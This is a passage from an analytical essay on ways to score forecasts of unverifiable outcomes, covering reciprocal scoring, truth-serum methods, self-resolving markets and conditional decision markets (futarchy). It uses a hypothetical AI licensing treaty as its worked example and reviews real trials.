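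People in the reciprocal group weren't especially good at guessing what superforecasters would say. Their median forecast for the number of earthquakes on 30 June was 133, close to the Brier group's 130 and far from the superforecasters' 180. They seem to have tried to forecast accurately and hoped that the superforecasters would agree, which is what the scheme's designers want. The links to past data that came with every question helped. No such data exists for the effect of a treaty on human survival, and participants who can't work out the answer may put more effort into guessing the other group's opinion.

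The experiment also had participants predict a panel whose skill was already known, whereas in the full method two groups predict each other.

### Two teams rank thirteen policies

Karger and colleagues used the full method in August 2020. They recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records and asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 under existing policies, and how many would die under each of eleven new policies and two bundles of them, if adopted immediately. The teams worked for two weeks and couldn't see one another's forecasts for the first four days. The table gives the median forecast of deaths avoided in 2020 for some of the policies.

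| Policy | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A little of that agreement follows from logic, since a bundle should save at least as many lives as any of its parts, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 at least as many as a ban on gatherings of more than 50. But these rules determine the order of only 7 of the 78 possible pairs. The NIH panels diverged when they discussed grant applications separately, but these teams ended up close together, so the order probably didn't depend on who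 happened to speak first.

The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September, more than the forecasters' 95th percentile of 300,000. These errors needn't change the ranking of policies, because policies that each prevent a fixed share of deaths rank in the same order whatever the total. They would matter to a funder comparing the cost per life saved.

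Later research on the policies supports some of the forecasters' ranking. A study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and other analyses found little evidence for contact tracing. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among the single policies. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than most American orders. That is reasonable, but it also shows how easily a definition can be used to defend a forecast that nobody can check.

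The estimated effect also depended on how it was calculated. The median forecaster thought the vaccine prize would prevent no deaths in 2020, but subtracting the median forecast of deaths with the prize from the median forecast without it gives 15,000 lives saved.

After the tournament, 19 experienced forecasters who knew what the researchers wanted completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their true beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Some thought the other team would be biased, and some had information they thought it lacked. Seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even where it might be wrong.

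### Paid to repeat the error

Someone in group A who has studied AI for years might believe the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and expect group B, who follow the subject less closely, to say 4%. If the prize is $100 minus $1 times the squared gap between their forecast and group B's, in percentage points, they expect to win about $36 less by saying 10% than by saying 4%. In the model above, they would report 5.2% if their concern for the truth were a quarter as strong as their interest in the prize (α = 1, π = 4).

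Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records are known to be well calibrated, so nobody should expect them to be biased. But superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. An expert who had expected this would have had to choose between reporting an honest forecast and reporting one more likely to win the prize.

The problem can get worse if forecasters misjudge one another's beliefs. Suppose all 24 privately believe 10%, and each thinks the others believe 4%. They all report 4% and win the full prize, and the foundation sees two independent groups agree on a figure that none of the forecasters believes.

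*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) shows that even diligent, unbiased forecasters have a reason to move towards what everyone believed at the start if they can't see one another's reports. For example, two analysts both begin 50% sure that a country will quit L, and each then does separate research that points the right way 80% of the time. The first analyst's research points to quitting, so that analyst should now believe 80%. There is a 68% chance that the second analyst's research agrees and they say 80%, and a 32% chance that it doesn't and they say 20%. The second analyst's expected report is therefore 61%, so the first does best by reporting 61%. Karger and colleagues' model avoids this only by assuming that forecasters have no starting belief.

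An organiser can reduce the temptation to report the expected consensus instead of one's own view by asking forecasters for two numbers, what they believe and what they expect others to say, and scoring only the second. A forecaster who believes 10% but expects others to say 4% can then report both. But the prize no longer gives them any reason to work hard on the 10%.

### What happened in the tournament on existential risk

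In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, each participant gave their own forecasts on questions about years after 2030, then predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The institute calls skill at predicting these groups' forecasts intersubjective accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. If the lower figure is right, L would prevent about a quarter as much AI extinction risk as the higher figure suggests.

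A supporter of the method would say that people who understand how others think have probably considered more of the arguments, so we should trust them more. There is some evidence that intersubjective accuracy is correlated with accuracy on short-range questions. But when the first 38 questions resolved, people's accuracy on them was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, so better forecasters don't generally seem to worry less.

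There are also more ordinary explanations. The superforecasters beat the experts at predicting superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their advantage could come from familiarity. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and those who do will score well if their views happen to be typical. Strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other participants were, but that error isn't evidence about AI itself.

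Even the choice of scale can favour cautious people. Suppose the group's real median is 1%, and one participant predicts it will be 0.01% while another predicts 10%. The squared gap in percentage points, which the COVID-19 tournament used for its payments, is about 1 for the first and 81 for the second. But in ratio terms, the first is off by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10, so the second is closer. An organiser who ranks forecasters of rare events this way should check whether the ranking changes on a different scale.

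### Rewarding opinions that others underestimate

Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a scheme in 2004 that doesn't reward people for agreeing with the majority. It is called the Bayesian truth serum. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. A person who chose answer k scores

ln(sₖ / gₖ) + w × Σ sⱼ ln(yⱼ / sⱼ)

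Here s is the share of people who chose an answer, g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is the person's own prediction. The sum runs over all the answers. The first part gives points for choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and w sets its weight.

Suppose the foundation asks 100 people whether L would cut the risk of the 2060 catastrophe by at least a percentage point. Forty say yes, and they predict that 40% of people will. The other 60 say no and predict that 20% will say yes. With w = 1, the scores are:

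| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean prediction | Points for the answer | Points for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | +0.42 | 0.00 | +0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71% | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

The minority wins because its opinion was more common than people expected. Before anyone knows the result, an honest answer has the higher expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. Someone who thinks yes therefore expects yes to be more common than the average person predicts. If people's starting beliefs lead to the predictions in this example, a sincere yes-voter expects about +0.25 points for answering yes and −0.25 for answering no. A sincere no-voter expects +0.03 for no and −0.61 for yes.

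The proof requires a large group, and it assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be and that the others answer honestly. A panel of seven experts on AI treaties would be too small, and people who have argued about AI risk for a decade don't start with the same beliefs. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a simpler related method called choice-matching, which scores people partly on how well others who gave the same answer predicted the overall distribution of answers.

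People can answer the truth serum's questions honestly and still be wrong, for example if all 100 sincerely overrate treaties. Prelec and others later used the same two questions to look for the right answer, choosing whichever one was more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect others to say yes. The few who know that it is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted. In the example about L, this rule would choose yes, against the majority.

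This method works when a minority knows a decisive fact and also knows that most people don't. That could be true for parts of L. For example, engineers who know that a monitoring device doesn't work yet probably also know that diplomats think it does. But nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe by 2060, and a minority that turns out larger than expected may just be one whose members don't talk about their views.

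### Scoring against a proxy

Another approach, called proxy scoring, starts from a stand-in for the truth, such as the average forecast of a trusted panel. If a forecaster reports q and the proxy turns out to be z, the penalty is (q − z)². The forecaster expects to pay

(q − m)² + v

where m is the value they expect the proxy to take and v is its variance. The best report is therefore m, and honesty pays only if the forecaster expects the proxy to equal their own belief on average. The proxy can be noisy, but it can't be predictably wrong.

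When that condition holds, scoring against a proxy can be better than scoring against the real outcome. Suppose events of a certain kind have a 10% chance, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 4%. The first forecaster leads by an average of 0.0036 per question. If the organiser scores real outcomes, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.036 per question, and the organiser needs about 400 independent questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error. If the organiser uses a panel whose answers average 10%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, the gap's standard deviation falls to 0.0036 and four questions are enough.

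But if the panel's answers average 4%, the worse forecaster gains the same lead just as quickly. A foundation that used such a proxy to choose graders for L would soon be confident in the wrong ones.

The June 2021 experiment was in effect a trial of proxy scoring, since participants earned points by matching a superforecaster panel. It went well because the panel was more accurate than the participants. The researchers could check this by the end of the month, but nobody can do the same for a panel forecasting the 2060 catastrophe.

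### Markets that pay out on their own last price

Srinivasan and colleagues tackle the problem of the two analysts with a self-resolving market, which combines this kind of scoring with a prediction market. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and replaces the latest one with their own. After every forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, and each earlier forecaster earns

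r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

where q is their forecast, q₀ is the one they replaced and r is the final one. Someone who moves the market from 10% to 20% earns 0.13 if it closes at 30% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 5%. The last few people before the close receive a flat fee instead, because they are too near the end for the final forecast to be a fair test of theirs. An organiser who wants about 40 scored forecasters, and 10 on the flat fee, sets the chance of closing at one in 50.

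The flat fee matters because people can influence those who come soon after them. Under this kind of score, a confident forecast that nearly matches a later one can pay more than a 50% forecast that matches exactly, so an early forecaster might exaggerate to push the next person towards certainty. That influence disappears if enough later forecasters have new evidence of their own.

Fresh evidence also solves the analysts' problem. The first analyst believed 80% but did best by reporting 61%, because the other had done only one piece of research. If the other analyst is replaced by a team of three who research separately and pool their findings, the best report rises to 70%. With a team of eleven it is 79%, because that much independent evidence makes the team a good substitute for the truth. But if all eleven relied on the same piece of research, they would count as one person, and the best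 report would again be 61%.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are perfectly rational, share the same starting beliefs, and have evidence that is informative but not overwhelmingly so, and independent once the truth is known. Ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions, but they pay out on a real event, which limits the damage when people share a mistake. Markets that pay out on a later price have no such limit. The proof also allows equilibria in which everyone repeats the same number. These are unattractive because nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everyone scored against the final forecast earns nothing.

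Srinivasan and colleagues haven't tested the design on people, and they list that as the most important next step. They note that experiments on peer prediction more generally have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares a self-resolving market to a bubble with no underlying value. It also describes a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices instead. The traders had believed that they would be paid on real results, so the case shows nothing about how people behave when they know that they will be paid on the final prices.

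### What agreement between groups can show

Suppose a foundation runs reciprocal scoring on L, and one group's median is a 1.0-point reduction in risk while the other's is 1.2. Subtracting one from the other removes the true effect and any error that both groups share. The 0.2-point gap therefore suggests that each group's own errors are small, but the gap would be the same whether the shared error was 0.1 points or 5. The two COVID-19 teams, for example, could have shared errors even though they didn't talk to each other, because they could draw on the same published epidemic models.

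A foundation can make agreement more informative by choosing groups that are likely to make different mistakes. It would learn more from agreement about L between arms-control scholars and AI engineers than from agreement between two groups of superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring is then harder, because the members of each group have to predict the answers of people who don't think like them. Karger and colleagues mention a related proposal that treats this difficulty as an advantage. It describes four schools of thought about China and suggests that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say.

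The foundation could apply this to L by asking each grader to predict the estimates of the treaty's strongest supporters and strongest critics. It could score the predictions within a week by asking those people for their estimates. A grader who expects the critics to say that L does nothing, when most of them say it makes things worse by driving training into secret facilities, has missed the main argument against it. The score would measure knowledge of the debate. In a later paper, Karger and colleagues likewise propose supplementing accuracy scores with intersubjective measures.

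The foundation could also use test questions, as Cooke's method does, to look for the shared error. It could add questions that will resolve within a year, such as how many inspectors L will hire, and use reciprocal scoring for all the questions. If both groups' medians are too high on the test questions, the same optimism may affect their estimates for 2060.

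## Do conditional prediction markets show what a policy causes?

Reciprocal scoring can't expose an error that both groups share, but traders in a prediction market lose money on such an error once the outcome is known. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome, such as the 2060 catastrophe, and the organiser cancels the bets unless the world adopts a particular proposal. The gap between the prices with and without adoption may forecast the proposal's impact, depending on how people decide whether to adopt it.

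### How the bets pay out

Suppose an exchange offers two contracts in 2027. The first pays $1 if governments adopt L by the end of 2028 and the catastrophe happens by 2060. If they don't adopt L, buyers get their money back. The second pays $1 if governments don't adopt L and the catastrophe happens, and buyers get their money back if governments adopt L. The table shows the results for someone who buys the first contract at 8 cents and someone who buys the second at 3 cents.

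| What happens | "Catastrophe with L", bought at 8¢ | "Catastrophe without L", bought at 3¢ |
|---|---|---|
| L adopted, catastrophe | Gains 92¢ | Refund |
| L adopted, no catastrophe | Loses 8¢ | Refund |
| L not adopted, catastrophe | Refund | Gains 97¢ |
| L not adopted, no catastrophe | Refund | Loses 3¢ |

If the chance of adoption is a, the chance of a catastrophe in worlds that adopt L is c, and the price is p, the buyer of the first contract expects to gain

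a(c − p)

This is zero when p equals c, whatever a is. Traders buy if they think c is higher than the price and sell if they think it is lower, so the price should settle near their combined estimate of c.

Refunds are awkward when people have already sold their contracts and withdrawn the money. *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a way to avoid them. Anyone can swap a dollar for two tickets, one worth $1 if governments adopt L and one worth $1 if they don't. Traders use the first kind of ticket to buy "catastrophe with L" contracts. If governments reject L, those tickets and contracts become worthless, but traders who kept their second ticket get their dollar back.

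### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, that people use to choose between the options. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes to run a government this way. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and check it afterward, and speculators would bet on it. A proposal would become law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected welfare.

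Hanson argues that many countries are poor because they adopt bad policies, usually against the advice of people who understood the consequences. He thinks putting those experts in charge wouldn't work, because they might serve themselves. In a market, anyone who can correct a wrong price can make money, and uninformed traders eventually lose money. Hanson cites orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's forecasts of printer sales. Those traders found out fairly soon whether they were right. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) works through thirty-three design issues that a real system would raise.

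### A good licence that looks harmful

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is dangerous, because advanced AI turns out to be hard to control, and an 80% chance that it is calm. Without a licence, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% in a dangerous world and 2% in a calm one. L halves both. Governments have seen warning signs that traders haven't, so they adopt L in 75% of dangerous worlds but only 5% of calm ones. Out of 1,000 such worlds:

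| | Worlds with L | Catastrophes with L | Worlds without L | Catastrophes without L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 150 | 15 | 50 | 10 |
| Calm | 40 | 0.4 | 760 | 15.2 |
| All | 190 | 15.4 | 810 | 25.2 |

L cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5.6% to 2.8%, because there would be 56 catastrophes if none of the 1,000 worlds had L and 28 if all of them did. But accurate markets would put the risk at 8.1% with L (15.4 catastrophes in 190 worlds) and 3.1% without it (25.2 in 810), so L would appear to add 5 percentage points of risk.

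The traders are right to treat news that governments have adopted L as evidence of danger, since 79% of the worlds that adopt it are dangerous, compared with 6% of those that don't. A trader who ignored this and sold "catastrophe with L" at 2.8 cents would lose an average of 5.3 cents each time L went ahead. Danger makes both adopting L and catastrophe more likely, which confounds the comparison.

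Markets are most likely to mislead about policies with modest benefits, because less confounding is enough to reverse the order of the prices. If governments adopt L in 5% of calm worlds, the prices make it look harmful once governments adopt it in more than about 17.5% of dangerous ones. For a licence that cut the risk by only a tenth, that threshold would be about 6%.

Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is. If governments mostly signed L when they already trusted one another, that trust would lower the risk by itself, but L would appear to have caused the reduction.

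*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives a real example from 2022 in which traders bet internet points instead of money. They put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and an implied 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could well lead to war. But declaring one would also suggest that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and might take other risks. The prices don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

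*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) had already shown that the problem doesn't require secret information. In its example, everybody agrees that the choice of president has no effect on whether a nuclear attack happens, yet market prices imply a one-third chance of an attack under one candidate and one-quarter under the other. The prices differ because an event after the trading but before the election affects both who wins and whether the attack happens.

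### What happens if the market decides

Letting the prices decide removes governments' private information from the decision, but Dynomight argues that this doesn't solve the problem. The main counterexample, which Hanson sets out and answers in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The exchange will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pay $1 for heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. A day before trading ends, everybody learns whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

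Until then, buying B carries almost no risk. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the exchange will flip it and the buyer will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. Even with a 5% chance that the exchange flips the wrong coin, a fair price for B is about 96 cents. When someone ran this as a real market, traders bid B far above A, although they all knew that A was slightly more likely to land heads.

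Those early prices did no harm because they were right again by closing time. In a second version, each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once and an equal chance that everybody learns what B is. Until they learn, B is worth about 74 cents, so if trading ends first, the exchange flips B, the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be larger. A trick coin with only a 45% chance of always landing heads would trade at 62 cents, and the exchange would still flip it instead of A.

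Hanson accepts that these prices are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then someone decides. If the decision immediately follows the price, no information can come out in between. An organiser who doesn't know when the decision will be made can open a new set of markets before each time it could be made, with "wait" as a third option. A contract on flipping B now is then worth 59 cents, because a later discovery about B can no longer affect it.

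Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that prices conditional on a decision differ from the decision's causal effects only when whoever decides uses information that the prices don't contain. Hanson therefore recommends letting the market decide directly, or having the people who decide trade in it and reveal what they know. The organiser should also announce when the decision will be made and pay more for information just beforehand. Hanson claims that this bias is rare, but supports the claim only with diagrams about firing a chief executive, which make different assumptions about how the two outcomes are related. Nobody has counted how often the bias affects real decisions.

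### Can a better payout formula help?

In later writing, the same blogger argues that no payout formula can make traders reveal what a policy would cause if the organiser refunds every bet on a rejected option. Suppose two traders agree about everything in the table above except the 810 worlds without L. One believes L would halve the risk there too, so imposing it everywhere would leave a 2.8% risk, while the other believes it would do nothing there, leaving 4.1%. Both expect the same results in every world where the bets count and the same refund in all the others. Any formula therefore gives them the same expected payment, and they will pay the same price for "catastrophe with L".

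The proof holds, but it depends on the refunds, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a way around it. The paper explains that a rule that always picks the option with the best price doesn't reliably reward honesty, whatever the scoring formula. A rule that gives every option some chance can do so if the organiser scales up payments on the unlikely ones. Suppose a foundation choosing between two options follows the prices 97.5% of the time and picks the other option 2.5% of the time. If it multiplies bets on the unlikely option by 40 (one divided by 0.025), traders expect the same payment on that option as if its market always counted. They then have to price how the option would turn out under all circumstances, because it could be picked at random in any of them.

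If the foundation always chooses the version with the highest price, a trader with no stake in the decision can profit from a bad choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) attributes this result to Othman and Sandholm. Suppose market prices imply that two versions of D have an 80% and a 30% chance of success, but one trader knows that the true chances are 80% and 70%. The trader can't earn anything on the first version, because its price is already right. If the trader pushes the second version's price to 81%, the foundation chooses that version, even though it is worse. In a market that pays for improvements in the Brier score, the trader's expected reward is 0.40² − 0.11², or about 0.15.

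### Deciding by dice

The same blogger suggests a way to randomise only about one decision in 20. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, they cancel every bet and decide however they like, including by looking at the prices. On 20, they flip a coin to decide and let the bets stand. Bets then count only when a coin has made the decision, so adoption can't be a sign of danger. In the example, the prices would be 2.8% and 5.6%.

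However, traders tie up their money for nothing nineteen times out of twenty. Research that would have earned $1,000 in an ordinary market earns about $50 on average here, so an organiser needs much larger markets to attract it. The organiser must also keep the promise to decide by coin flip when the die shows 20, which a foundation could do for a grant but forty governments won't do for a treaty.

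Hanson's version is milder. He would randomly block about 5% of the proposals that a market had accepted, because randomly doing something nobody wanted is usually worse than randomly declining to do something. A commenter asks whether the bets would also have to depend on the random choice, and the example with L suggests that they would. Blocking 5% of adoptions moves the price without L only from 3.1% to 3.3%, because the blocked worlds are few compared with the 810 that never wanted a licence. A separate market that counts only when governments had accepted L and the random draw blocked it would show 16.2%, twice the 8.1% with L. That market would settle in fewer than one world in a hundred. It would also measure L's effect only in worlds that choose it, most of which are dangerous, and not the effect of imposing L everywhere.

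Other repairs avoid dice:

- Bets could count only if a vote is almost tied, an idea that Dynomight credits to Hanson. Whether 66 or 67 American senators vote for L is close to luck. But such votes are rare, and a treaty that barely passes may work differently from a popular one.
- The organiser could run separate markets for dangerous and calm worlds and combine the prices. In the example this gives the right answer. But someone has to define "dangerous" in advance, and ten yes-or-no factors like it would need 2,048 markets.
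- Traders could bet on what the prices will be the day before the decision. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2026) proposes this for elections.

Alexander's method works if everybody knows by that day whether the world is dangerous. The prices with and without L will then be 10% and 20% in a dangerous world, and 1% and 2% in a calm one. Today's best predictions of those prices are 2.8% and 5.6%, which are the causal figures. These bets also settle in 2028, which frees the money long before 2060. But if governments still have secret information that day, the prices with and without L will be 8.1% and 3.1%, and the second set of markets will only predict the same wrong numbers.

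### The claim that no payout can work

Other critics have since argued that a futarchy can't be saved, because no payout both rewards knowledge of causes and lets anyone act on it. They point out that traders' beliefs alone can create confounding. For example, a useless monument might cost one point on a welfare scale, where welfare without it is 100 in good times and 90 in bad times, each equally likely. If traders believe that the market approves monuments in 60% of good times and 40% of bad ones, they will treat approval as evidence of good times. Expected welfare is then 95 with the monument and 94 without it, so the market approves it. The belief is partly self-fulfilling, because traders with good news about the economy will buy the contract that pays out in good times.

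This requires traders to have news at the moment of decision that prices don't yet reflect. If the chance of approval were 51% in good times and 49% otherwise, approval would be worth only 0.2 points as a signal and the monument would fail. Hanson's defence works when closing prices reflect nearly everything traders know. If much of that knowledge is still scattered, the critics are right, which is a problem for conditional markets because scattered knowledge is the main reason to run one.

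The critics also reject using dice to make some of the decisions. Suppose a contractor wants a government job, the bets count 1% of the time, and officials follow the prices in 80% of the remaining cases. The contractor's bets would lose in about one case in 200, so it could risk about 160 times the job's value to prop up its price and still expect to gain. Honest traders would have to lock up similar sums to oppose it.

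This is a serious objection about money, but it doesn't prove that these markets can't work. If bets count only when a coin flip decides the policy, an honest trader's best price is the one that reflects the policy's causal effect, even if officials use the prices to decide the rest of the time. An organiser could also run 200 unrelated markets at once and let one chosen at random count, so that the same dollar backs a trader's bets in all of them. That would reduce honest traders' costs, though it would help the contractor too.

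Which side is right about L depends on who decides and what they know. The table uses the same example throughout.

| Rule for deciding | Price with L | Price without L |
|---|---|---|
| Governments decide on secret information | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Governments decide after the danger becomes public | 10% or 1% | 20% or 2% |
| Prices decide at a fixed moment, with no later news and no private knowledge left | 2.8% | 5.6% |
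| A coin decides | 2.8% | 5.6% |

The first row is the most realistic for a treaty, so Dynomight's warning applies fully to L. Hanson's remedies suit an organisation that can bind itself, such as a company or a foundation choosing its own grants. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking forecasters to suppose a policy takes effect immediately. An organiser can't do this with bets that pay out on real events.

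### Waiting until 2060

Even without confounding, a market would be unreliable for a bet that lasts 33 years. At a 4% annual return, a dollar in 2060 is worth 27 cents in 2027. A trader who thinks the catastrophe has a 5% chance would therefore pay at most 1.4 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens and at most 26 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If the first contract cost between 1.4 and 74 cents, this trader would buy neither, so the price could be very wrong without anyone profiting by correcting it.

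An exchange can remove the discount by letting people bet with assets that grow, such as index fund shares. But the reward for correcting a small error is still tiny. If the price is 8% and the trader is right that it should be 5%, betting against the catastrophe turns 92 cents into an expected 95 cents, on top of the fund's growth. That is an extra 0.1% a year, which fees would easily exceed. Traders can sell before 2060, but then they are betting on what later traders will pay, as in self-resolving markets.

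Disasters distort prices further because winnings are worth less afterwards. The exchange may have closed, and the money may buy little. If traders treat a dollar after the disaster as worth a quarter of an ordinary dollar, true risks of 5.6% and 2.8% would appear as prices of about 1.5% and 0.7%. The prices keep the order and rough ratio of the risks, but L seems to remove 0.7 percentage points of risk instead of 2.8. A funder who compared that figure with the cost of an unrelated programme would undervalue L by a factor of about four.

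Thin trading makes all these problems worse. Exchanges list what people want to bet on, and in early 2026 sport made up 81% of the monthly volume at Kalshi and 37% at Polymarket, two of the biggest prediction markets. Alexander notes that many of the questions behind important disagreements have distant dates, depend on conditions or are hard to settle, which discourages exchanges from listing them. A market on L might attract a few dozen people, and one careless bet could move a price from 1% to 3%.

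Somebody also has to decide who won. Kalshi leaves this to its staff. Polymarket leaves it to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit money to those on the winning side. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and voters switched sides several times on whether his jacket counted as one. In another case, traders holding the losing side requested a ruling at a time when few informed people would vote, and won. A judge in 2060 would have to decide whether a pandemic and the famine after it were one catastrophe, and whether a treaty that half its members had ignored still counted as adopted. Traders who don't trust the judge will pay less for that reason too.

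### What the trials found

The best-designed trial used a decision market to choose which published experiments to repeat, rather than which policy to adopt. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 findings would hold up. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. The team multiplied payoffs on those 17 by 8.5, the inverse of their chance of selection, to make them worth trading too.

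After 4,412 trades and 26 repeated experiments, 83% of the highest-priced group and 33% of the lowest-priced group replicated. The correlation between price and result was 0.505, but with only 26 studies, the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.71. The average price was 58.5%, close to the 54% that replicated.

This shows that people will trade sensibly under a random rule. But choosing to repeat an experiment doesn't change whether its finding is true, so there was no policy effect to estimate and almost no risk of confounding. The results also came back soon, and research staff could settle each one with a fixed statistical test.

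In 2025 Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, tried futarchy on its grants. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, its usual grants council and a decision market each picked five projects from the same 22, and each winner was to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens. Traders predicted how much each project would increase user deposits on the network over 84 days. The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 people who made 5,898 trades with play money.

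Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. The difference came mainly from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's favourite was also the worst performer of all, with deposits that stayed at zero after traders had predicted an increase of $59 million. One reader calculated that traders had predicted a total increase of about $239 million for the market's five choices, and the actual increase was $31 million.

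Traders had predicted how much each project would grow if it received a grant, and projects with grants did seem to grow more. Optimism's later *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cut-off, which had almost identical prices. After adjusting for each project's earlier growth, it no longer found a clear effect of the grants. Traders may have favored projects that would have grown anyway. But with five winners and 17 losers, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

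The comparison with the council is also in dispute. One respondent in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* complains that the council had to rank the projects without knowing how they would use the money, although assessing such plans is its main job. Optimism replies that the council was free to run the process as usual. In *InfoFi Domain*, the people who ran the market describe the same trial as a 219-fold improvement in deposits per token, but that figure comes largely from the one successful project. If the council had given that project one more point, most of the gap would have disappeared.

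MetaDAO has used decision markets for longer, with real money. It is a cryptocurrency platform on which groups let traders decide how to spend a shared treasury. For each proposal, people trade the group's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and the proposal goes ahead if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the pass market. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reports that by October 2026 such markets governed $50.5 million across 22 groups.

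Traders in these markets have overruled insiders. Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy* describes a vote to destroy some of MetaDAO's own tokens against its team's wishes, and the fund mtnCapital returning its money to holders after traders approved its closure. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* explains that MetaDAO lends part of each new token's trading pool to its decision markets, which directly addresses thin trading. Six groups launched tokens that quarter. But MetaDAO's founder told Blockworks, in *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model*, that people found futarchy harder to learn than expected.

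This doesn't show that the groups made better decisions than they would have by voting, because there were no similar groups to compare them with. A token's price is also a very convenient measure of success, since it is available within minutes and everyone agrees what it is. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes decision markets used to choose research projects for a programme called MARS. The projects had no such measure, so the organisers averaged predictions of several short-term results. A market on L would need a similar stand-in for the 2060 outcome, with the weaknesses of any surrogate.

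### Traders with something to gain

Someone who would profit from a decision may be willing to lose money on bets that bring it about. An AI company that expected the licence L to cost it a billion dollars could spend millions on bets that make the licence look dangerous. The usual defence, that other traders can profit by betting against a distorted price, works in a busy market that settles soon. In a market on 2060, those traders have to wait 33 years to collect, need enough money to match the company, and can't be sure that the company doesn't know something they don't.

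*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes further weaknesses in markets based on token prices. A proposer can keep important details vague, so that sceptics are afraid to bet against the plan in case it is better than it looks. A proposer can also threaten to do damage if the plan is rejected, which accurately lowers the token's price conditional on rejection. For L, a powerful government could announce that it will start an unrestricted training race unless the others accept its preferred version. Traders would be right to price in the threat, so the government would benefit from making it.

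The remedies in that analysis require people who can reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts. Those people could also block good proposals or let their own through. MetaDAO already has a similar group of six people, and Blockworks reports that any three of them can agree to remove or cancel a proposal.

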